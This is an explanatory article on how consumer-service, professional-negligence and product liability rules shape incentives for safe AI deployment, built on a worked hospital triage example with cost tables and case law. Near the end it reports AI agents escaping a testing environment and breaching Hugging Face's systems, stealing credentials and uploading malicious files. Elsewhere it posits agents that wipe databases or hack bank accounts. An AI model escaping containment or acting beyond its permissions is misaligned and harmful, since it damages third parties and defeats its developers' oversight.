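# Consumer-service, professional-negligence and product liability: how each shapes incentives for safe AI deployment

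## Liability rules, the AI supply chain and a worked case

Under liability law, a person who suffers harm can recover the loss from whoever caused it. Most of this law is old and general, and the same few doctrines cover car crashes, polluted streams and drugs with bad side effects. Courts now have to apply those doctrines to artificial intelligence, such as a coding agent that wipes a company's database or a diagnostic tool that reads a cancer as benign. A lawyer can classify such an accident in more than one way, as a faulty consumer service, a professional's negligence or a defective product. The classification affects whether the victim collects anything, and from whom. Because companies anticipate what they might have to pay, it also affects how much they spend on preventing accidents and how much AI they use.

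### What a liability rule does

Liability rules compensate people who have been harmed and deter people from causing harm. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* illustrates deterrence with a house whose chimney has a one percent chance of sending out a spark that sets a roof alight and does $10,000 of damage. The expected loss, the damage times its probability, is $100. A spark-catcher costs $80. If the owner's own roof is at risk, the owner will buy one even without a liability rule. If the wind carries the sparks to the neighbour's roof, the owner would be spending $80 to save somebody else $100, and probably won't. If the owner is liable for the neighbour's fires, the owner bears the $100 expected loss and will buy the spark-catcher.

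Compensation and deterrence usually arrive together because the injurer pays the victim, but a rule can provide one without the other. Health insurance pays a victim's bills and gives the injurer no reason to be careful. Conversely, Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the field, that injurers could pay the state for the harm they cause while victims bore their own losses. Both sides would then have the right incentives, but victims would get nothing. A company's incentive to be careful depends on how much it expects to pay, regardless of who receives the money.

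Lawyers call that bill "damages", and two basic rules determine when it must be paid. Under negligence, the party that caused the harm pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution a court requires. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Suppose the owner fits the spark-catcher, but a freak spark gets through and burns the neighbour's roof. The neighbour bears the loss under negligence, and the owner bears it under strict liability. Negligence is by far the more common rule. Courts mostly keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

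The same contrast applies to AI companies. In van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a user asks a powerful model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts. Under negligence, a court would have to decide whether the model's developer took reasonable precautions against this. Under strict liability, the developer could be liable even if it had. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably come to treat building frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity and apply strict liability to it, but courts are slow to add activities to that category. They also think tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract) is a weaker tool than regulation overall, and would probably pick regulation if they had to choose one. They support liability partly because it already exists, whereas they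 saw little or no US regulation of frontier AI development when they wrote.

### Developers, deployers, products and services

In this hypothetical case, a private hospital chain runs an AI triage assistant. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant advises them to come in at once, book an appointment or stay at home. The chain pays another company for access to the underlying model. That company also offers a free chatbot to the public, and some people ask it about their chest pains.

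The developer is the company that builds or trains the AI model or system, and the deployer is the company or professional that uses the system to serve people. The triage assistant's developer and deployer are different firms, and either could have prevented an accident. The developer could have tested the model on emergencies, and the hospital could have had a nurse review doubtful cases. The free chatbot is developed and deployed by the same company.

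The line between a product and a service is harder to draw. Traditionally, a product is a thing that someone makes, sells and then gives up control of, while a service is work that one party does for another, such as treating a patient or running a bank account. The triage assistant is arguably both, because it is software that the hospital gets from a supplier and also part of the care that the hospital provides.

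The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which overhauls product liability in the member states, expressly lists software as a product. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 does not mention AI, but Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, read its definitions as wide enough to cover AI models and the applications built on them. On their reading, a model's developer would be a manufacturer, and a company that merely uses the model to serve customers would be a service provider.

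Their own example shows that this sorting does not fully settle liability. A hospital's diagnostic tool misses a patient's cancer. The fault might lie with the algorithm's developer, the equipment maker that built it into a machine, the hospital that relied on it, or even the data supplier, if the training images came from too narrow a range of patients. Kumar and colleagues suspect that all of them may share the blame, but find no method in the Act for dividing it.

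### Three ways to frame the same accident

Consumer-service liability makes a paid provider liable to its customer for a faulty service. The main example here is India, where the term is "deficiency in service". It covers faults and imperfections in the service as well as negligence that causes loss or injury. In 1995 India's Supreme Court ruled that patients could use consumer law against doctors and hospitals, and in September 2026 it dismissed a last-resort petition against that ruling (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court upholds doctors’ liability under consumer protection law*, 2026). Special tribunals called consumer commissions routinely hear such claims. In a case described in Mishra's *Contradictions In Medical Records* (2026), the national commission upheld a finding of negligence against a hospital and its cardiologist.

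Courts judge professional negligence by doctors, lawyers and other skilled professionals largely by what the profession accepts. Under the best-known version of this standard, the Bolam test, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of peers would have acted the same way. India's Supreme Court endorsed the test for doctors in *Jacob Mathew* (2005). An AI triage assistant is not a member of a profession, so a professional-negligence claim would normally be brought against the doctor or hospital that relied on it, and much would depend on whether competent colleagues also rely on such tools.

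Product liability depends on whether a product has a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that legislation requires. The victim does not have to show that anybody was careless. They can also bypass the hospital and claim against the manufacturer, even if they have never dealt with that company. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability in the United States as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state, so the label lawyers often use, "strict liability", is too simple there.

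The label determines who may sue, what that person must prove and who pays. Suppose the hospital's AI assistant tells a man with a heart attack to rest at home. As a paying customer, he can sue the hospital over a deficient service. If he sues for professional negligence, he has to show that the hospital or its doctors fell below the standard of their peers, which a hospital using the same assistant as everyone else may be able to deny. If he sues over a defective product, the professional standard no longer applies and the developer becomes the obvious defendant. But he then has to show that the software was defective, which is hard for a patient to do with a large AI model. The European directive makes this somewhat easier through court-ordered disclosure of evidence and, in technically complex cases, a presumption of defect that the company has to rebut.

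Suppose the same man asks the free chatbot instead. Free services fall outside India's consumer law, and because no doctor was involved, the professional standard does not obviously apply. In Europe, he could still treat the chatbot as a product, since the directive covers commercial products supplied free of charge. Elsewhere he may have to rely on ordinary negligence, which is based on people's general duty to take reasonable care towards anyone they foreseeably put at risk. In a similar case, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges in a California court that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

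The three framings overlap. Indian consumer law applies to doctors, but they can still defend themselves by citing the practice of their peers. The European directive leaves victims free to bring contract or negligence claims under national law as well. A claimant's lawyer will generally plead every available claim, so a company has to plan for the least favourable framing a court might accept.

### The numbers

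We can compare how these labels affect safety by putting invented, round figures on the hospital and its triage assistant. Suppose a missed emergency causes $100,000 of harm. How often one happens depends on the precautions taken. Moderate precautions might mean testing the assistant on known emergencies and sending unclear cases to a nurse, and heavy ones might mean having a nurse read most conversations.

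| Precautions | Cost of precautions per consultation | Missed emergencies per 100,000 consultations | Expected harm per consultation | Total cost per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $10 | $10 |
| Moderate | $3 | 4 | $4 | $7 |
| Heavy | $6 | 3 | $3 | $9 |

The last column is the quantity economists want to minimize. In Shavell's notation it is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm. For moderate precautions it is $3 + 0.00004 × $100,000 = $7, the lowest of the three.

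Heavy precautions prevent the most accidents, but moderate precautions are the better choice if $100,000 is the right figure for the harm from each accident. Over a million consultations, moderate precautions cost $3 million and cut missed emergencies from 100 to 40, or $50,000 per accident prevented. Heavy precautions cost another $3 million and prevent only 10 more accidents, or $300,000 for each additional accident prevented, which is three times the harm avoided.

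The recommendation depends heavily on the $100,000 figure. With the same accident rates, moderate precautions are cheapest if the harm per missed emergency is between $50,000 and $300,000, and heavy precautions are cheapest above that. A death would presumably cause far more than $300,000 in harm, so the $100,000 makes most sense as an average over many missed emergencies, most of which lead to longer or costlier treatment. Anyone who thinks the average should be higher will want more care than the table recommends and higher damages from the courts.

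Consultations also differ in value. They fall into five groups of one million, worth $20, $12, $8, $6 and $4 per consultation before subtracting the cost of precautions and expected harm. A consultation in the top group might catch something serious in a patient who lives hours from a clinic, while one in the bottom group might reassure somebody with a cold. The hospital chooses how much to spend on precautions per consultation, which economists call its care level, and how many of the groups to serve, which is its activity level.

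With no liability and no worry about its reputation, the hospital would spend nothing on precautions. It would save $3 per consultation, and its patients would bear $6 more in expected harm, much as the neighbour bears the risk in the chimney example.

### The law in December 2026

None of the three jurisdictions has a settled answer for a case like this. In India, existing consumer law applies, but Kumar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer cases in the courts by August. The new European rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Germany passed its implementing law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), while Austria's bill had not reached parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and members of the European Parliament were split over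 reviving it (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). In the United States, liability is mostly state law, and the courts are working it out one lawsuit at a time. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

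## Care: how each rule makes a company take precautions

Without liability, the hospital in the worked case takes no precautions with its AI triage assistant. *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) showed that either strict liability or negligence can lead a company to take the right amount of care. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, Brown's model was the first formal economic model of accident law.

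The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the court knows how much care is right and can see how much the company took, and that the company knows what the court will require. It also assumes that only the company can prevent the accident, that victims always sue when they have a case, and that the company can always pay. Harm that the company doesn't pay for weakens every rule and is a separate problem, but the other assumptions directly affect the choice between the two rules.

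### The basic result

Let *x*\* be the level of spending on precautions that minimizes the total cost of a consultation, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. For the hospital, *x*\* is $3, the cost of moderate precautions.

Under strict liability, the company pays for its precautions and for every accident. Its expected cost is therefore *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is also the expected cost to society, so the company minimizes both by choosing *x*\*.

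The proof for negligence has two steps. Suppose courts set due care at exactly *x*\*. A company that spends more than *x*\* gains nothing, because *x*\* already protects it from liability. A company that spends less than *x*\* has to pay for its accidents, so its bill is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Since *x*\* minimizes that sum,

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h* ≥ *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h* > *x*\*.

The right-hand end is what the company would pay if it took due care. Taking less care costs it more, so the company also chooses *x*\*.

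In the worked case, the hospital's bill per consultation looks like this:

| Precautions | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence, with moderate precautions as due care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Moderate | $3 | $7 | $3 |
| Heavy | $6 | $9 | $6 |

The hospital picks the smallest number in whichever column applies, so it takes no precautions if it faces no liability and moderate precautions under either rule. The $4 of residual risk falls on the hospital under strict liability and on the patients under negligence. This difference affects how widely the hospital wants to deploy the assistant, but not how careful it is in each consultation.

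Under negligence, the hospital's costs drop sharply once it reaches due care. Going from no precautions to moderate ones saves it $7, compared with $3 under strict liability. This gives the hospital a strong reason to comply, even if the court sets the wrong standard. If a court mistakenly decided that due care meant heavy precautions, the hospital would pay $10 with no precautions, $7 with moderate ones and $6 with heavy ones. It would choose heavy precautions and waste $2 per consultation. Strict liability avoids this error because the court doesn't have to set a level of care.

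Shavell points out that in the model, if courts set the standard of due care correctly, every company meets it and no court ever finds anyone negligent. Patients do win negligence cases, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail in practice.

### How a court would find the right level

The best-known method for deciding whether someone was careless comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from its pier in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours earlier. To decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, Judge Hand compared the burden of preventing an accident (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss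 it would cause (*L*). Omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*.

Under the Hand formula, the hospital must take moderate precautions but not heavy ones, which cost another $3 and prevent only $1 more of expected harm. The court has to compare each level of precaution with the one below it. A patient's lawyer would prefer to compare heavy precautions with none, because spending $6 to prevent $7 of expected harm makes heavy precautions look obligatory. A court that doesn't know about the moderate option might accept that comparison.

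Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) applies the formula to an AI developer deciding whether to spend an extra hour reviewing code before release. A mistake would cause $20,000 of harm, and the review cuts its probability from 10% to 9%, so the hour prevents $200 of expected harm. If the developer gives up $100 of other work to do the review, its expected costs, including that $100, fall from $2,000 to $100 under negligence and to $1,900 under strict liability. The review is therefore worthwhile under either rule. Sarel notes that a court needs a lot of information for the negligence calculation: which precautions were possible, what they cost, and how likely and how large the harm was.

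### When courts follow custom

A court without those figures may rely on what other companies do. Suppose no hospital in the region tests its triage assistant or has a nurse check unclear cases. If the court treats this custom as due care, a hospital that takes no precautions pays nothing, as it would without liability, and its patients bear the full $10 of expected harm. A hospital that had nurses check unclear cases would pay $3 more per consultation than its rivals and get no legal benefit, so the custom would tend to persist. If the custom were heavy precautions, the rule would preserve those instead. The Bolam test creates some of this risk in medicine because it defers to professional opinion.

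American negligence law generally gives custom less weight. In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have warned it of the storm. Only one line of coastal tugs equipped its boats with receivers, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed custom. Hand (1932) rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A federal court in New York was still quoting the Second Circuit's opinion in 2000, in a dispute over a trucker's duty to follow temperature instructions. The quoted passage says that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

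Legal scholars have applied the tugboat case to AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats safety logs and risk assessments as the modern equivalent of the radio and argues that once they are available, a developer has a duty to act on them, whatever its competitors do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that companies create evidence against themselves when they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A court could use those standards to measure reasonable care and find a company negligent for missing them. This would give voluntary commitments some legal force, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

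Custom still carries some weight. In the barge case, Hand left open whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night, and thought custom might properly settle the question. Custom was also attractive because a court that overrides it has to do the difficult work of assessing costs and risks itself.

### When nobody knows the standard

Courts require "reasonable" care, and a company has to guess in advance what a court will consider reasonable after an accident. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analyzed what a company does when it knows only how likely a court is to find a given level of care reasonable. The company has a reason to take too little care, since it may not have to pay for some of the harm it causes. It also has a reason to take too much, since each extra precaution improves its chance of paying nothing.

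To see which reason wins, let *G*(*x*) be the probability that a court holds the company liable for an accident after it has spent *x* on care. This probability falls as *x* rises. The company's expected bill is *x* + *G*(*x*)*p*(*x*)*h*. At *x*\*, another dollar of care prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. The company therefore gains by going beyond *x*\* if

−*G*′(*x*\*) × *p*(*x*\*)*h* > 1 − *G*(*x*\*),

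where *G*′ is the rate at which the probability of liability changes with spending. The left side is the value of a better chance of escaping the bill. The right side is the part of the extra dollar's benefit that goes to victims whom the company would never have had to compensate.

Suppose the hospital takes moderate precautions, leaving $4 of expected harm, and expects a court to rule against it half the time. Then the right side is 0.5. Suppose also that the hospital can adjust its precautions a dollar at a time. Another dollar pays for itself if it cuts the probability of losing by more than 12.5 percentage points. This can happen even if the court does not favor patients. Calfee and Craswell describe a plausible case in which errors in both directions are equally likely and companies still tend to overcomply.

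Whether companies take too much care or too little depends largely on how vague the standard is. If they know roughly what it requires, a small safety margin greatly reduces their legal risk, so they take too much. If they have little idea what it requires, a little more care barely changes their odds of being found liable, so they take too little. Suppose courts would rule against the hospital 30% of the time if it took no precautions, 10% of the time if it took moderate ones and never if it took heavy ones. Its expected costs, including both precautions and damages, would be $3, $3.40 and $6, so it would take no precautions. Courts have decided few cases about AI, so too little care seems the more likely problem for now.

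These figures assume that a negligent company pays for all its accidents. A court might instead charge only for those that due care would have prevented, which for a hospital with no precautions is 6 out of every 10. If everybody knows the standard, the hospital still has reason to comply, because it would pay $3 for complying and $6 for doing nothing. But Calfee and Craswell find that when the standard is uncertain, this rule can only lead to too little care. A company that narrowly misses the standard owes almost nothing, so it has no reason to leave a safety margin.

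Some scholars defend vague standards because precautions cost some companies more than others, while a clear standard leads many of them to do exactly what it requires. A large hospital chain that could cheaply do more has no legal reason to do so. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) show that a vague standard can lead companies with cheap precautions to take more and those with expensive ones to take less. They also argue that people guess the standard partly from their own circumstances, so anyone who finds precautions cheap will expect courts to demand more. This second mechanism fits an individual better than a hospital chain with a legal department. Strict liability produces the same useful variation without vagueness, because each company weighs the cost of its precautions against the harm it will have to pay for.

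### Precautions that a court cannot see

Care usually has several dimensions, and a court can observe only some of them. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives the example of a court that may be able to establish how fast a driver was going but not how often the driver looked in the rear-view mirror. Negligence therefore gives the driver a reason to slow down but not to check the mirror. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the accident regardless of fault and so has a reason to do both.

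AI developers take many precautions that are hard for a court to judge. They choose and clean training data, and they do red-teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its failures. A court can find out whether red-teaming took place, but it will have more trouble finding out whether the testers were any good or whether they stopped when the results became inconvenient.

Suppose the hospital can test its assistant superficially or thoroughly, and the paperwork looks the same either way. Thorough testing adds $1 to the $3 cost of moderate precautions and cuts the expected harm from $4 to $2, so the total cost falls from $7 to $6. Under strict liability, the hospital bears this total, so it tests thoroughly. Under negligence, superficial testing satisfies the court. Thorough testing would raise the hospital's cost from $3 to $4, and the $2 reduction in harm would benefit its patients.

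### When the victim can take care too

Some victims could have prevented the harm themselves. When a coding agent wipes a company's database, the company could have kept a backup. Shavell's numerical example of a two-sided accident fits this case. The accident would cost $100, care costs the developer $3 and the customer $2, and the probabilities are as follows:

| Developer takes care | Customer takes care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
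|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15% | $15 | $15 |
| No | Yes | 12% | $12 | $14 |
| Yes | No | 10% | $10 | $13 |
| Yes | Yes | 6% | $6 | $11 |

It is best if both the developer and the customer take care. But under plain strict liability only the developer does, because the customer expects full compensation for a lost database and so has no reason to spend $2 protecting it.

The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. A customer without a backup would then bear $10 of expected harm, so the customer spends $2 to make one. The developer still has to compensate careful customers, so it spends $3 to cut its expected liability from $12 to $6. An ordinary negligence rule also gets both sides to take care. The developer takes due care to avoid liability, so the customer bears any remaining losses and has reason to make a backup. In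 theory, a negligence rule therefore doesn't need a contributory negligence defence.

Comparative negligence is a milder alternative to contributory negligence that divides the loss between the parties when both were careless. In the barge case, the company claiming for the sunken *Anna C* was at fault for the missing attendant, so it had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Sarel gives a modern example in which a lawyer relies on ChatGPT's output without checking it and loses $1,000. Checking would have cost $50 and reduced the loss to $800. The lawyer gets nothing under contributory negligence, but can still claim $800 under comparative negligence, because checking would not have prevented that part of the loss. In the simple model, the choice between these defences makes no difference, because neither side is ever careless. It matters when people make mistakes or misjudge what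 the court expects of them.

The worry about careless victims is much weaker for physical injuries. Shavell notes that money does not fully compensate people for serious injury or death, so they have their own reasons to be careful. A man with chest pains will describe them carefully even if he could sue the hospital afterwards. Other victims have no chance to take care. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the examples of a patient who doesn't know that an AI system analyzed their scan, and a cyclist hit by a car who had no idea that it was partly driving itself. Plain strict liability does little to reduce victims' care in such cases, but a defence of this kind is probably needed to keep businesses making backups of the databases they hand to coding agents.

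### What a court has to know

Every rule requires a court to establish the harm and its cause. Beyond that, the requirements differ considerably:

| Rule | What else the court must establish |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | How careful the victim was, and how careful the victim should have been |
| Negligence, judged by the Hand formula | How careful the company was, and what each possible precaution would have cost and prevented |
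| Negligence, judged by custom | How careful the company was, and what similar companies do |

Strict liability loses much of its advantage when the victim's care also matters. Shavell points out that the right level of care for one side generally depends on what the other side can do. A court can't decide how thoroughly a lawyer should check an AI tool's output without some idea of how reliable the tool ought to be. However, the court still doesn't have to find out what the developer actually did.

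That saving is the main argument for making AI developers strictly liable. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) argue that a developer holds much information that outsiders cannot easily get or understand, and that perhaps only the developer can accurately judge the risks of a particular algorithmic design. They would hold developers strictly liable for risks that were predictable given the state of the art. Most deployers would be liable only for fault, unless their use of AI was especially dangerous.

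According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts turned to strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century because injured people had trouble proving that manufacturers had been negligent. Courts have since moved back towards a negligence standard for faulty designs and warnings, but the article still considers truly strict liability a viable path for AI. The training of a large AI model is presumably even harder for an outsider to reconstruct than a factory's quality control.

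Herbosch thinks such arguments exaggerate how strange AI is, and that AI mostly fits existing tort law. Patients often struggle to prove that a doctor's treatment caused their injury, and courts could extend the methods they developed for those cases to AI. But the comparison with medicine is more useful for causation than for care, since it doesn't show that a court could tell good red-teaming from bad.

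*Operational Agency* addresses care more directly. A court can examine the system's logs, the developer's risk assessments and its choice of safeguards, including whether they were robust and whether a human could intervene. None of this requires understanding what happens inside the model. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that safety documentation has improved oversight in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and that openness reduces the liability of responsible developers. In favour of negligence, Sarel adds that courts applying strict liability never examine how careful companies are, so they learn nothing about it.

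Courts can easily check many precautions from records, such as whether a hospital had a nurse on duty or whether a developer released a model after its own tests had found a serious fault. But the company writes most of these records itself, and they are better evidence that it took a step than that it did the step well. If a recorded warning creates a duty to act, staff may also learn not to write warnings down, and a court can't order a company to disclose documents that don't exist.

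Accident rates are harder to misrepresent. With thorough testing, the hospital's assistant misses 2 emergencies per 100,000 consultations, and with perfunctory testing it misses 4. Over a million consultations, it would miss about 20 instead of 40, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. A court could infer poor testing from the results if someone had counted the misses and the hospitals it compared had similar patients. A clinic with 50,000 consultations would expect one miss with thorough testing and two with perfunctory testing, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

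Accident rates therefore work best for widely used systems that cause frequent, moderate harm. They are almost useless for a rare disaster, such as a model that breaks into bank accounts once in its lifetime. Before the first such accident there is no rate, and afterwards the court must again judge the developer's red-teaming from the developer's own files. On care alone, strict liability has its clearest advantage over negligence in these rare disasters, as long as the developer can pay for the damage.

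## Activity: how much AI is deployed, and for what

In the worked case, the number of accidents depends on both how careful the hospital is in each consultation and how many consultations it hands to its AI triage assistant. With moderate precautions, the assistant misses 120 emergencies over three million consultations and 200 over five million. A court that looks only at the hospital's precautions would treat both situations the same, because the hospital is equally careful in each.

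### Why negligence leads to too much activity

The distinction between care and activity comes from Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Let *z* be the number of consultations and *b*(*z*) the hospital's benefit from them. Each extra consultation adds less than the one before, because the hospital starts with the patients who gain most. Since each consultation has a total cost of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the net benefit to society is

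*b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*).

The right level of care is still *x*\*, since whatever makes one consultation cheapest makes a million of them cheapest. The right number of consultations, *z*\*, is the point at which one more is worth exactly what it costs:

*b*′(*z*\*) = *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*,

where *b*′(*z*) is the benefit of one more consultation.

Under strict liability, the hospital bears the whole cost of another consultation, including the expected harm, so it stops at the efficient number, *z*\*. Under negligence, a hospital that takes due care pays only the cost of that care, *x*\*, so it adds consultations until the benefit of one more, *b*′(*z*), falls to *x*\*. If any risk remains despite due care, the hospital goes past *z*\* and uses the assistant too much.

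In the worked case, *x*\* is $3 and the residual risk is $4 per consultation. Suppose for now that the hospital collects the full value of each consultation and that patients know nothing about the risk.

| Group of one million consultations | Value of each | Value minus total cost of $7 | Worth it to the hospital under strict liability ($7 each)? | Worth it to the hospital under negligence ($3 each)? |
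|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | $13 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $12 | $5 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $8 | $1 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | $6 | −$1 | No | Yes |
| Fifth | $4 | −$3 | No | Yes |

Strict liability leads the hospital to serve three groups, for a net benefit of $19 million, while negligence leads it to serve all five. The last two groups produce $10 million of value but cost $6 million in precautions and $8 million in harm, so serving them reduces the net benefit to $15 million. The extra two million consultations include 80 missed emergencies, none caused by a lack of due care.

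Without liability, the hospital would serve all five groups and take no precautions. The consultations would be worth $50 million and do $50 million of harm, for a net benefit of zero. Negligence therefore achieves $15 million of the possible $19 million net benefit, and strict liability adds the other $4 million. With these numbers, the level of care matters much more than the level of activity.

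That ranking depends on how much risk remains after due care. If *b*′(*z*) falls in a straight line, doubling that risk doubles both the number of excess consultations the hospital provides and the loss on the least valuable one, so the total loss quadruples. The activity problem is negligible for a tool that sorts photographs, but it could be larger than the care problem for an AI agent with access to thousands of companies' networks.

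### When victims choose their own exposure

The same reasoning applies to victims. A pedestrian decides how far to walk along a busy road as well as how carefully to cross it. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, a careful pedestrian recovers every loss and has no reason to walk less. Under negligence, drivers take due care, so pedestrians bear the remaining losses and consider the danger when deciding how far to walk. Shavell concludes in the 2005 survey that negligence is the better rule if controlling victims' level of activity is more important than controlling injurers'.

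No liability rule that depends only on how careful the injurer and victim were can lead both to choose the right level of activity. A driver and a pedestrian, for example, would each have to bear the whole expected harm of an extra mile. Damages can't achieve this because they only move the loss from one to the other. Both would bear it in full only if injurers paid the state instead of their victims.

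A version of this problem arises with coding agents. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of wiping any database it works on. Most customers have a database worth $10,000 and an expected loss of $10, but one in a hundred has a database worth $1 million and an expected loss of $1,000. Under strict liability, the developer adds about $20 to everyone's price to cover the damages it expects to pay. A customer with a $1 million database will then give the agent a job worth $300, even though the expected loss is $1,000. Under negligence, this customer bears the loss and keeps the agent away from the database.

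People who never chose to deal with an AI system are less able to adjust in this way. If an AI agent hacks someone's bank account, that person could have avoided the danger only by not having an account. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, expects strict liability's advantage in controlling injurers' behaviour to be generally larger than negligence's advantage in controlling victims' behaviour.

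### Customers who can see the risk

The hospital's patients are its customers and can refuse to buy. Suppose competition drives the price of a consultation down to the hospital's cost. Under strict liability the price is $7, and patients are fully insured against a missed emergency. Under negligence the price is $3, but a patient who knows about the $4 of residual risk treats the consultation as costing $7. Only the first three groups buy under either rule. Negligence no longer leads to more consultations than strict liability, because patients take account of the harm that the hospital ignores.

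Polinsky (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting*, extended the comparison to markets, where prices determine how much activity takes place. The result for customers depends on how well they judge the risk:

| Risk that patients perceive | Apparent cost under negligence | Groups that buy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | Five | $15 million |
| $2 (half) | $5 | Four | $18 million |
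| $4 (all) | $7 | Three | $19 million |
| $8 (double) | $11 | Two | $18 million |

Under strict liability, three groups buy in every row, because a patient who expects full compensation doesn't need to estimate the risk. Strict liability therefore helps when patients overestimate the risk as well as when they are unaware of it.

Polinsky and Rogerson (1983) showed in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* that negligence can be a better rule than strict liability when customers underestimate the risk and sellers can charge more than their costs. Suppose a dominant hospital adds $2 to its price. Under strict liability, a consultation costs $9 and only two groups buy. Under negligence, patients who perceive half the risk see a cost of $7, and the right three groups buy because the markup and the misperception cancel out. This could matter in practice because a handful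 of companies dominate frontier AI, although it would take luck for the two errors to be the same size.

Patients who know how careful each hospital is can also give hospitals a reason to take care, in place of liability. The apparent cost would be $10 with no precautions and $7 with moderate precautions, so these patients would choose the more careful hospital. But if patients know only the average miss rate for all hospitals, a hospital that improves its own rate gets no extra business.

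Patients probably see much less than half of the risk from a new triage tool, since they have no miss rates to consult and someone told to rest at home may never learn that the advice was wrong. Weil (2025) similarly notes in *The case for AI liability* that market pressure is weaker when harms are hard to detect or switching is expensive. Customers still put some pressure on companies. For example, a company that wipes its clients' databases will lose clients.

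### Strangers, and the Hugging Face breach

People with no connection to an AI company can't put market pressure on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hugging Face had not bought anything that exposed it to the test, and the danger to its systems did not lower the price of any OpenAI product.

According to Porcaro (2026), *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had breached several other public services. The known loss of data was fairly harmless, since the agents took the answers to a test of hacking ability. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September, alleging that roughly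 700 agents took part, stole credentials and uploaded malicious files (ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

A nonprofit is suing OpenAI under California's computer crime law over a breach of Hugging Face by AI agents. The suit argues that OpenAI knowingly accessed the systems without permission, a claim OpenAI calls "completely without merit". It also cites a California law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The suit doesn't ask the court to choose between negligence and strict liability, and that law leaves open whether a company that took every reasonable precaution has to pay.

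Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive instead asked for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the models did (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). A well-known company can make such a demand publicly and hope to embarrass OpenAI into agreeing. Most non-customers can't do that, so liability matters more for them than for customers.

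### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made the most developed argument that negligence cannot control frontier AI because of the activity problem. His 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits somebody with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They will ask whether a developer did the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations, but not whether it should have released a model whose capabilities and goals it poorly understood.

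Weil adds that frontier AI remains dangerous even after a developer has taken all the standard precautions, because making AI systems reliably do what people intend is an unsolved research problem. A developer could use every known safeguard and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

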